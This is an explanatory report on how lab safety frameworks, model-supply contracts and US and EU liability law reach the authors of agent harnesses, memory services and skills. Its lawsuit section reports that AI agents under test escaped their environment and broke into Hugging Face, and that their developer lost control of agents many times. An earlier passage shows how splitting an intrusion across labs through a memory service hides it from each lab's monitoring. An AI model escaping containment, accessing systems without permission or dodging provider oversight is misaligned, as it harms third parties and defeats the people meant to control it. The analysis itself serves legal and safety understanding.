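| Code of Practice, July 2025 | "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" to the expected use | A safety margin that covers later capability gains | Material changes in the model's tools, use or integrations; normally every six months for a lab's most capable models |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "best presently-available scaffolds" | Treats any single test as a lower bound on capability | Deployment changes that make earlier reports inapplicable; better elicitation techniques |
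| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" | An alert threshold below the critical level | More frequent tests if progress outruns the buffer |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 | Considers the scaffolding a realistic attacker would have | A forecast of gains before the next round of tests | A fourfold rise in effective computing, or six months of accumulated elicitation improvements |

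Labs revise these documents often. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the edition cited in the table, so its row describes an earlier approach. It is also worth checking for newer editions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents before relying on their rows.

Of the four documents, the Code comes closest to naming third-party products. A signatory must consider integrations it knows are already used with similar models, unless it can rule out the same use of its own model. OpenClaw is so well known that a signatory would struggle to justify leaving an agent of that kind out of its tests. OpenAI's wording sets a higher standard for the scaffold, but OpenAI decides which scaffold is best and could choose an in-house harness. None of the four documents requires a lab to test a particular outside skill or memory service, or requires the author of one to hand it over.

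The allowance for later improvement matters most to scaffold authors, because their next release may use it up. Suppose a lab will add safeguards once its model can solve a share *T* of some attack tasks. It expects new scaffolds to add *g* points a month, will test again in Δ*t* months, and thinks its own test may have missed *e* points. It should act when the measured score reaches

*A* = *T* − *g*Δ*t* − *e*

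If *T* is 50%, *g* is 1.5 points a month, Δ*t* is six months and *e* is 4 points, the alert threshold is 37%. A model that scores 36% passes. If somebody uploads a skill the next day that adds 15 points, the model reaches 51% almost six months before the lab planned to test it again. A gain of that size is plausible, since the curated skills in SkillsBench added 18.9 points on its small set of cybersecurity tasks. A lab therefore needs to monitor what other people publish as well as test on a schedule.

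Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, make the same point in general terms. Better scaffolding can call for new safeguards even when the model hasn't changed, and thresholds need margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising for such a young field, and they measure written commitments, not what the companies do in practice.

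Their finding about vague language matters more in practice to a scaffold author. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to predict when a lab will restrict access to a model. The law may encourage such phrases. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A lab that promises to test with the best available scaffolds therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises appropriate scaffolds.

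### What an author agrees to

An author who opens an account with a lab becomes its customer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard commercial terms require customers to follow the lab's usage policy and take responsibility for what their own users do through the account, and bar them from using the model's output to train a competing model. The lab can suspend or close the account of a customer who breaks the terms. Larger partners may get their own contract. OpenAI typically negotiates one with a company the size of SpaceX, partly so that the integration "provides for safety at scale", according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*.

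Responsibility for users is the most consequential term for the memory company, because all its customers' conversations reach the lab through one account. If one customer's agent writes extortion emails and the memory company asks the rented model to summarise them, the lab sees a violation by the memory company. Suspending the account would stop the summaries for every customer. The company therefore needs the same prohibitions in its own terms and a way to cut off a single customer. It should also label each request with an anonymous identifier for the customer, which OpenAI's interface supports, so that the lab can act against that customer alone.

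A model supplier's ban on using its model's output to train competing models could apply to the harness company, because the company post-trains on its agent's records. The ban doesn't cover records made with the company's own open-weight model. But if customers can also run the agent on a rented model, some records will contain that model's output, and training on them may break the contract. The company can avoid this by storing each model's records separately and leaving the rented model's records out of training.

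Labs also give some customers more access than others. Since 2025, OpenAI has required developers to verify their organisation's identity before using some models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that relax cybersecurity filters for vetted users, and labs have made similar exceptions for some biology researchers. Because the vetting applies to the customer, not the skill, the network-checking skill, whose publisher may never have dealt with the lab, might work well for a verified security firm but get refusals for an anonymous user of the same model.

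| Party | Who has the contract with the lab | What the lab can see | What the lab can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | Each user | Each user's requests | A user's access, or a login method the harness uses |
| The memory company | The company | The text it sends for summarising | Summaries for all customers |
| The skill publisher | Each user | The skill's text, once an agent loads it | A request or a user's account |
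| The marketplace operator | Nobody, unless it rents a model to scan uploads | Nothing, or the uploads it sends | Nothing, or the scanning |
| The harness company | Nobody, for its own open-weight model | Nothing | Nothing |

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's plan to stop supplying Cursor shows how a lab uses these powers against a large scaffold company. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would wind down the contract, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, and said Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

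OpenAI explained its decision to pull its models from Cursor by saying it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both companies. The violation Musk admitted was distillation, or training one company's model on another model's output, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that it had "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra. Only this last reason resembles a frontier developer's duty extending to a scaffold company. A supplier in any industry might drop a customer for the others.

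The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI's statement doesn't give the length, but the date it chose was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, which suggests a 90-day period. An author who might sell its company should look for this kind of clause, because the sale can put its model supply at risk even if the product stays the same.

The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models available in Grok Build and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that it includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models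 and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

OpenAI hasn't described the protections in any detail. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from the technology news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wants more revenue before it lists its shares, and that SpaceX would like to sell OpenAI computing power. The new agreement fits OpenAI's original explanation, since better protections could have solved a problem of trust, but it fits these commercial motives equally well.

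### Anthropic and third-party harnesses

Anthropic's dispute with harness developers was about how users paid for Claude. A Claude subscription has a flat monthly price with usage limits, while a customer with an API key (a code that identifies the account) pays for each token. Many people had connected OpenClaw and other harnesses to their subscriptions.

Early in 2026, Anthropic changed its servers and several harnesses stopped working at once, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). In February, Anthropic revised its terms to restrict subscription logins to its own products. From 4 April, subscriptions no longer covered use through OpenClaw, and Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all third-party harnesses. Users could still run these harnesses on Claude by buying extra usage or using an API key. The Next Web (2026) reported that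 some users' costs would rise by up to 50 times. Anthropic offered refunds and a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason. Subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026). An agent can run all day, while flat prices are set for a person who stops to read and sleep. 字母榜 cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time.

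There was also a technical reason. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026), Anthropic designs its own tools to reuse as much earlier processing as possible, a technique called prompt caching. If an agent makes 50 calls, each with the same 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation, reprocessing that text every time means processing 5 million tokens. If reused text costs a tenth as much, the session costs about as much as processing 500,000 tokens. Caching works only when the start of the prompt stays the same, so a harness that rearranges its context between calls can cost the lab several times more for the same task.

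In May, Anthropic planned to readmit third-party agents through a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, which would expire if unused. On 15 June it paused the plan, about two hours after announcing that it had begun, according to 字母榜. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) stated that day that third-party app usage would still draw on subscription limits. But in July the blog Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted a warning in Pi, another harness, that third-party use with a Claude login "is billed per token". The two statements may cover different software, since Anthropic's statement concerned apps built with its software kit and Pi runs its own loop.

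Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* tells developers who build products on Claude to use API keys, and bars them from offering a Claude.ai login in their own applications or sending requests through their users' subscriptions. A framework's maintainer may never have agreed to this rule, but Anthropic can enforce it on its servers without a contract. The maintainer's users would then suddenly lose the feature.

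Cherny's published reasons were about capacity and engineering, not safety, and Anthropic still let anyone with an API key use OpenClaw. The dispute therefore shows how much power a lab has over scaffold authors, but it does not show that labs use that power to pass on their safety duties.

### Where the supplier can't reach

A lab can control a scaffold only while the scaffold depends on the lab's servers. Developers of open-weight models have no such control after release. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, once someone downloads the weights, the developer can't monitor how that copy is used, set rate limits, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model. Another person can put the model in an agent and redistribute it without the developer's knowledge. Toh and Jain also cite work by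 Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

The harness company is in this position. It may have accepted a licence that forbids certain uses, but the original developer can't see whether the company complies, and the developer's safety tests didn't cover the altered model or its harness. Removing a model from the internet wouldn't affect the company's copy.

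Toh and Jain propose that regulators or safety institutes sort AI systems into three tiers. Only vetted organisations could use systems in the highest tier, and the weights of those systems could not be publicly downloaded. The criteria include autonomy as well as capability, so a system that works for long periods with authority to take outside actions moves towards the top tier even if its test scores would put it lower. A harness often provides that autonomy, which means a harness author could change the tier of somebody else's model. The scheme would help with future models but couldn't recall weights already in circulation, and regulators would have to decide which combination of model and harness to classify.

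A harness that works with several labs can get around a refusal or a ban by sending the request to another supplier. After Anthropic's April decision, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said that OpenAI and Chinese companies still supported OpenClaw, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of its user traffic, so OpenAI's planned cut-off would have affected few requests had it gone ahead. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

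Memory makes misuse harder to spot because a lab sees only the entries that reach the model in each call. For example, somebody planning an intrusion over several weeks might have an agent running on one lab's model map a company's network and store the results in a memory service. A few days later, the agent could switch to a second lab's model, retrieve two of the entries and ask for a script that tests one type of server. An administrator might reasonably make either request, and only the memory service has a record that connects them.

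A lab could require the memory company to look for such patterns or open its store to inspection. Customers would have to accept that a company they never chose could read months of their work, including work they did with other suppliers' models. Customers whose agents store memory in files on their own machines, as OpenClaw does, would avoid this, but the lab would see even less of their work.

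### The case for the labs and for the developers

Labs have a good argument for keeping the right to refuse service. They have legal duties about what their models do in other people's software, and they pay to run those models. A lab that had to serve every harness on equal terms would struggle to stop one that removed safeguards or copied its model through distillation. OpenAI's list of broken contracts is at least a specific reason to distrust a particular owner.

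Scaffold developers object that their suppliers are also their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open source. Truell made a milder complaint, writing in a post quoted by International Business Times that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business".

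Steinberger has an interest in the dispute, since he works at OpenAI and Anthropic had already forced him to rename his project. Cherny contributed code that made OpenClaw's caching more efficient, which would be odd if Anthropic simply wanted the project to fail. But Anthropic kept the flat price for its own harness while removing it from rivals, and capacity alone doesn't explain why a rival that uses the cache well lost the flat price. A fairer rule would limit tokens or cache use for every harness, including Claude Code.

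A small author can't negotiate such a rule or get the long notice that Cursor had, but can let users supply their own keys, as Cursor did, and keep a second lab's model tested and ready. These are sensible precautions against a supplier that may change its prices or withdraw access. However, they also mean that if the first lab withdraws access for a good safety reason, the agent will keep running on the second lab's model.

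## Liability when an agent built on the software causes harm

A lab's contract terms bind only the customers who accept them. A stranger whose computers an agent damages is not bound by them and can sue under ordinary liability law, which applies regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. A scaffold author can therefore be sued even if no frontier AI law covers them.

Suppose a small IT firm manages its clients' networks. It runs the maintainer's harness on its own machines with a rented model, stores the agent's notes with the memory company, and has installed the skill publisher's network-checking skill from the marketplace. The firm tells the agent to check a client's network. The memory service returns an undated note with the client's internet addresses from two years ago, which now belong to a web-hosting company with no connection to any of these parties. The publisher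 wrote the skill's script to find security holes without changing anything, but one of its tests overwrites files. The harness runs the script without asking anyone, as it does by default.

| Who loses | What they lose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The web host | Two storage units, ruined beyond repair | $30,000 |
| The web host | The cost of investigating and restoring files | $50,000 |
| The web host | Refunds to customers for three days offline | $120,000 |
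| Online shops on its servers | Sales | $400,000 |
| Families who stored photos there | Photos with no other copy | Hard to price |

### Negligence in the United States

Speakers at an October discussion of AI agents at the Congressional Internet Caucus said that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

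The duty of care is fairly easy to establish in California. People are generally responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee explains in its analysis of AB 316, a recent law on AI and legal defences. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee adds in its analysis that everyone owes the duty not to injure others "without contract", so it doesn't matter that the web host never dealt with the skill publisher. Courts can still make exceptions, mainly where the harm was hard to foresee, and other states may be slower to find that a programmer owes a duty to strangers.

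Foreseeability depends a lot on what the defendant already knew. Anyone who publishes a tool for probing networks can expect somebody to use it on the wrong network. The best evidence of what the maintainer knew may be the project's public issue tracker. If six users have complained there that the harness ran destructive commands without asking, the web host's lawyers can find those complaints before filing suit and use them to argue that the maintainer knew of the risk.

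Each party could have taken a simple precaution. The publisher could have tested the script on a spare machine, the memory company could have stored a date with each entry, and the maintainer could have made the harness ask before it changed another computer. The IT firm could have checked the addresses. The firm is the easiest party to hold liable because it chose the job and left the agent unattended.

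Causation is where agents differ most from older software, because an investigator can often rerun the event. Suppose an expert restores the logs and repeats the job 20 times with the original note, and the agent attacks the web host 17 times. With a date added to the note, it does so twice. Assuming that the date never makes an attack more likely, the share of attacks that the missing date explains is

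(17 − 2) / 17 = 88%

A civil plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more than 50% likely to be true, so this is good evidence against the memory company even with only 20 runs. The same method works for the skill, since the expert can swap the faulty test for a harmless one. It doesn't work for the missing approval prompt, because the answer depends on whether a tired employee would have clicked "yes". The expert also needs the exact context the model received, and the lab must still offer the same model.

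The injury requirement excludes most of the financial losses. Under the economic-loss rule, a person who lost only money, with no injury to their body or property, generally can't recover it in negligence. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income when a gas storage field leaked near Los Angeles. The online shops are in the same position, so they almost certainly can't recover their $400,000 in negligence. The web host can claim for the ruined storage units and for losses that follow from that damage. American courts disagree on whether overwritten files count as damaged property. Negligence therefore covers between $30,000 and $200,000 of the $600,000 in losses that can be priced.

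A related form of the rule applies to the IT firm's own losses. If the firm loses a client because the memory service returned bad notes, it normally has to sue under its contract with the memory company, and that contract probably caps what it can claim.

### Whether the software is a product

A plaintiff who sues over a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, at least when the product departs from its own design. (When the design itself is the problem, most states compare it with a reasonable alternative, a test close to negligence.) Product liability applies to software only if the software counts as a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines a product as tangible personal property but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way. SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk*,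 a commentary for security professionals, notes that US courts have historically treated software as a service but have begun to let product claims against AI companies proceed.

DT Next's *Product liability*, a reprint of a New York Times editorial, describes one such case. The mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after talking with a chatbot sued its maker, Character.AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The ruling did not decide whether Character.AI was liable, and it doesn't bind other courts.

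The distinction between design and ideas matters for skills because many of them are mostly prose. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a guidebook, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The appeals court held that the book's contents weren't a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. A skill with only written instructions looks like the guidebook. The network-checking skill has a script that overwrote files when it ran, so its publisher has a much weaker argument that the skill isn't a product.

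Even if an agent is a product, most scaffold authors supply only a part of it. Section 5 of the Restatement's volume on products liability makes a component supplier liable in two situations:

- the component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm;
- the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

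A company isn't liable merely for selling a sound component that somebody else uses badly. The memory company would argue that its service worked as advertised by returning the closest entry, and that the IT firm should have stored dates. The web host would reply that a memory service that can't distinguish old facts from current ones is itself defective. If the memory company's engineers had helped the firm design the agent, chosen which notes it kept and tuned the retrieval, the second situation, substantial participation, might apply as well. Giving customers general documentation or technical advice usually doesn't count as substantial participation. The Florida judge also let the mother proceed against Google on the theory that it had helped integrate its models into the Character.AI app, so courts may be willing to apply this exception to AI suppliers.

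Section 5 covers those "engaged in the business" of selling or distributing components. This wording probably excludes the maintainer, who has no business, and the skill publisher, who gives away one skill. Both can still face a negligence claim.

### What a disclaimer is worth

Open-source licences such as the MIT licence provide software "as is" and disclaim liability. The disclaimer is a condition of using the code, so the maintainer has a decent defence if the IT firm sues. The web host never used the software or accepted the licence, and its claim doesn't depend on one, so the disclaimer can't take away its rights.

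A commercial supplier is slightly better protected if its customers agree to reimburse it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The memory company could copy that clause, but it would still have to answer the web host's claim itself, and it could recover only what the customer can pay.

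Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops plaintiffs from treating an online service, such as a skill marketplace, as the publisher of what other people post. This protection doesn't cover the marketplace operator's own statements about how it vets skills.

### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, California law has barred the IT firm from arguing in its defense that nobody told the agent to attack the web host. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, as it appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

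The IT firm used the AI. If it had bought the harness company's agent instead, the harness company would have developed and modified it. Whether the others developed, modified or used the AI depends on what "the AI" means. Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI much as the frontier AI laws do, as a machine-based system whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". If that means the model alone, the maintainer didn't develop, modify or use it. If it means the whole agent, the maintainer developed a large part of it, and the memory company arguably modified it with every new entry.

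Section 1714.46 seems better read as covering the whole agent than the model alone. A model influences very little until a harness acts on its text, and the section has none of the provisions on weights and training data that tie the frontier AI laws to the model.

The question has limited importance for a scaffold author because the section creates no new duty. The web host still has to prove negligence or a defective product, and defendants can still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The memory company can't plead that the agent decided by itself to attack, but it can argue that nobody could have expected an agent to treat an old note as permission. Judges will have to decide when such a foreseeability argument amounts to the barred claim that the agent acted by itself.

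Evidence of other people's fault affects who finally pays. Suppose a jury values the web host's recoverable losses at $200,000 and divides the fault like this:

| Defendant | Share of fault | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The IT firm | 50% | $100,000 |
| The skill publisher | 25% | $50,000 |
| The memory company | 15% | $30,000 |
| The maintainer | 10% | $20,000 |

In California, each defendant who is at fault can owe the whole of the plaintiff's monetary loss. The web host could collect all $200,000 from the memory company, which would then have to pursue the others for $170,000. If the IT firm is bankrupt and the two individuals have no savings, the company with 15% of the fault pays everything. Many other states would limit it to its $30,000 share or something close to it. (New York's clause on blaming others changes none of this.)

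Even a 10% share of the fault is a problem for a volunteer maintainer with no company, because a judgment can be collected from their personal assets. This is a practical reason for popular projects to move into a foundation.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product whether people install it or use it online, and makes its maker liable for a defect without proof of fault. Information isn't a product, and Recital 13 gives e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples of information. A skill made only of instructions is probably information. A script that an agent runs straight from its source code is harder to classify, but the recital seems to mean code as something to read, so it may not cover a script that causes damage when it runs.

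The Directive compensates only natural persons, for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them, and pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability. If the same accident happened in Europe, the web host and the shops would get nothing under the Directive for their $600,000 in losses. They would have to rely on national fault-based law, which stays in force. The families could claim the cost of restoring their photos, unless they can get them back free, and compensation for distress where national law allows it.

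The IT firm counts as a manufacturer because the definition includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". A business puts a product into service when it first uses the product commercially. Because the firm assembled the agent, it is liable for the agent's defects and for defects in any component it integrated.

The memory company is liable alongside the firm if its service was defective and made the agent defective. Neither can reduce what it owes the families by blaming a third party, so the memory company would owe them just as much if a hacker had planted the old addresses. Neither can exclude its liability to the families by contract.

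The families would also find it easier to prove their case than the web host would in California. If a court finds the case excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the families need only show that the product was likely defective and that the defect likely caused the loss. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds, the court presumes that its product was defective.

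#### Learning after release

Under the Directive, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. These provisions concern the product, not the model's weights. Memory entries never count as training under the AI Act, but an agent that changes its behaviour because of them has learned in the ordinary sense, and there is no reason to think the Directive's meaning is narrower.

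Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect arose after release. That defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The harness company therefore can't use the defence when the defect comes from what its agent learned from a customer after release.

A manufacturer doesn't consent to an integration merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. A harness author therefore doesn't control a memory service just because the harness can connect to it. But if the harness company presents a particular memory service as part of its agent, it is liable for that service's defects too.

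#### Open source and small companies

Free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity is exempt. The maintainer is therefore exempt, and the skill publisher is probably not liable either, because even a skill with no open licence counts as being on the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. Charging a price would end the exemption, and so would supplying the software in exchange for users' personal data, which includes using the data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. For example, a free harness would be a commercial product if its maintainer sold usage records to advertisers.

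A company that builds an exempt component into its own product takes on liability for it. If the harness company had started from the maintainer's code, it would have to compensate the families for harm caused by a defect in that code and couldn't recover the money from the maintainer under the Directive.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the rest. Under Article 12(2), however, a manufacturer can't seek a contribution from the supplier of a defective software component if the supplier was a small enterprise when it released the component and the manufacturer waived the right by contract. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting its partner and linked companies. Suppose the memory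 company qualifies and the IT firm has signed a waiver. If the IT firm then pays the families €40,000, it can't reclaim any of that from the memory company. The families can still sue the memory company directly.

Germany's and Slovakia's draft laws omit this rule, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026). The German government considers the rule unnecessary because companies can already agree on such waivers. But German courts check standard terms for fairness even between businesses, so a memory company with German customers would do better to negotiate the waiver individually.

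#### Dates and national laws

Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. The rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December, because, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains, a correction moved the date in the original text forward by a day. The firm sorted the 27 states in late summer:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
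| Done | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Of the countries with drafts, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along, and they expected to pass their laws in the autumn. A directive doesn't by itself create claims between private parties, so if Spain misses the deadline, a Spanish family has to rely on Spain's existing law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows.

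National laws will also differ in places. Finland's draft has no defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, while Germany's keeps it. Denmark plans to hold distributors liable unless they prove they weren't at fault. Under the Directive, a distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. A marketplace whose sponsorship made it a commercial distributor would have trouble naming either when the publisher is anonymous.

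An agent that was on the market before the cut-off can still come under the new rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that "any substantial modification or update" may have this effect. "Update" is probably too broad, since the Directive treats a modified product as new only if the change is substantial. Recital 40 accepts that continuous learning can be a substantial modification. In theory, then, an agent that a firm installed in October 2026 could come under the Directive the following spring because of information it had since stored in memory.

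| Party | Best US claim against it | Main obstacle | Under the Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IT firm | Negligence | Few | Manufacturer of the agent |
| The maintainer | Negligence, for the default setting | Proving that a prompt would have helped | Exempt |
| The memory company | Negligence or a defective component | Whether a service is a product | Component manufacturer |
| The skill publisher | Negligence, for the faulty test | Collecting any money | Probably outside |
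| The marketplace operator | Negligence | Section 230 | At most a distributor |
| The harness company, if the firm had used its agent | Negligence or a defective product | Whether a service is a product | Manufacturer |

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The lawsuits that followed are the first real tests of several of these arguments, although none of the defendants is a scaffold author.

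Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on California's computer crime law, which lets victims sue a person who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone to access it. LASST cites AB 316 to block the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

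LASST may have trouble with both laws. AB 316 removes a defence, but LASST would still have to prove that someone at OpenAI acted knowingly. AB 316 also applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the computers belonged to Hugging Face, not LASST.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under different laws, those on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed earlier signs of escape, while assuring the public that it kept strict control. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking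 risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified.

Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that he wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe. The first order would not affect a scaffold author, who develops no models, but an order like the second could apply to anyone's advertising.

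The foreseeability argument transfers best to scaffold authors. It requires a record of earlier warnings, which a public issue tracker can supply. The claim about misleading assurances transfers nearly as well. A harness company that advertises "safe by default" while its agent runs scripts without asking has made the kind of statement Bonta is suing over, and the Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive claims.

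The computer crime theory mostly fits whoever operates the agent. The IT firm started the run, but it believed the addresses were its client's, so "knowingly and without permission" is hard to prove. The statute also covers a person who knowingly provides a means of illegal access. That could apply to a publisher who wrote a skill for burglars, but is unlikely to apply to one who wrote a security test with a bug in it. Public nuisance is the weakest fit, because courts often expect the defendant to control the source of the harm, and the maintainer has no control over the software once it is downloaded.

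Congress may add a new claim. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, and Dickinson Wright reads it as exposing both the people who build agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when agents hack something. A harness maintainer could plausibly count as someone who builds agents, depending on the bill's definitions. The bill faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

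### Weil's case for stricter liability

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks current law answers it badly. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, he compares the hack with a human employee breaking into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. OpenAI would be liable for that employee's wrongdoing on the job, however carefully it had hired and trained them. The rule doesn't apply to an AI agent, which isn't an employee or a legal person. The federal hacking statute is also written for humans, since it covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation.

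That leaves negligence, and Weil doubts a negligence claim would succeed even against OpenAI. Given what it knew, OpenAI may have acted reasonably in relaxing a model's safeguards for testing. A plaintiff would have to establish what reasonable care requires in training and containing a frontier model, when developers can't verify whether a model is aligned. The defendant also holds most of the evidence.

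One possible change would treat an AI system as if it had legal duties of its own, making the company liable for the system's misconduct in the course of an assigned task. Weil compares this to a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Similarly, a company would escape liability if its model pursued a goal that it had picked up in training and that nobody intended. Weil therefore turns to strict liability for activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, under which the person responsible must pay without proof of fault, as the keeper of a wild animal must. In October, Weil returned to the subject in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), which proposes three changes meant to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic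 risks.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite. The company that hosts a model and the person who uses it might then each be liable for the full loss. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* lists the older Restatement's six considerations for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous: whether the risk of harm is high, how likely the harm is to be great, whether care can remove the risk, whether the activity is common, whether it suits its location, and its value to the community.

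By those criteria, the IT firm's job looks much less like blasting than OpenAI's tests do. Checking networks is common and valuable work, and a dated note or an approval prompt would have removed most of the risk. The rule also applies to whoever carries out the dangerous activity, and courts have rarely extended it to suppliers, so it might reach the IT firm, or the harness company if that company ran the agent, but probably not the maintainer. A version of Weil's employee rule would have much the same result, because the IT firm gave the agent its task.

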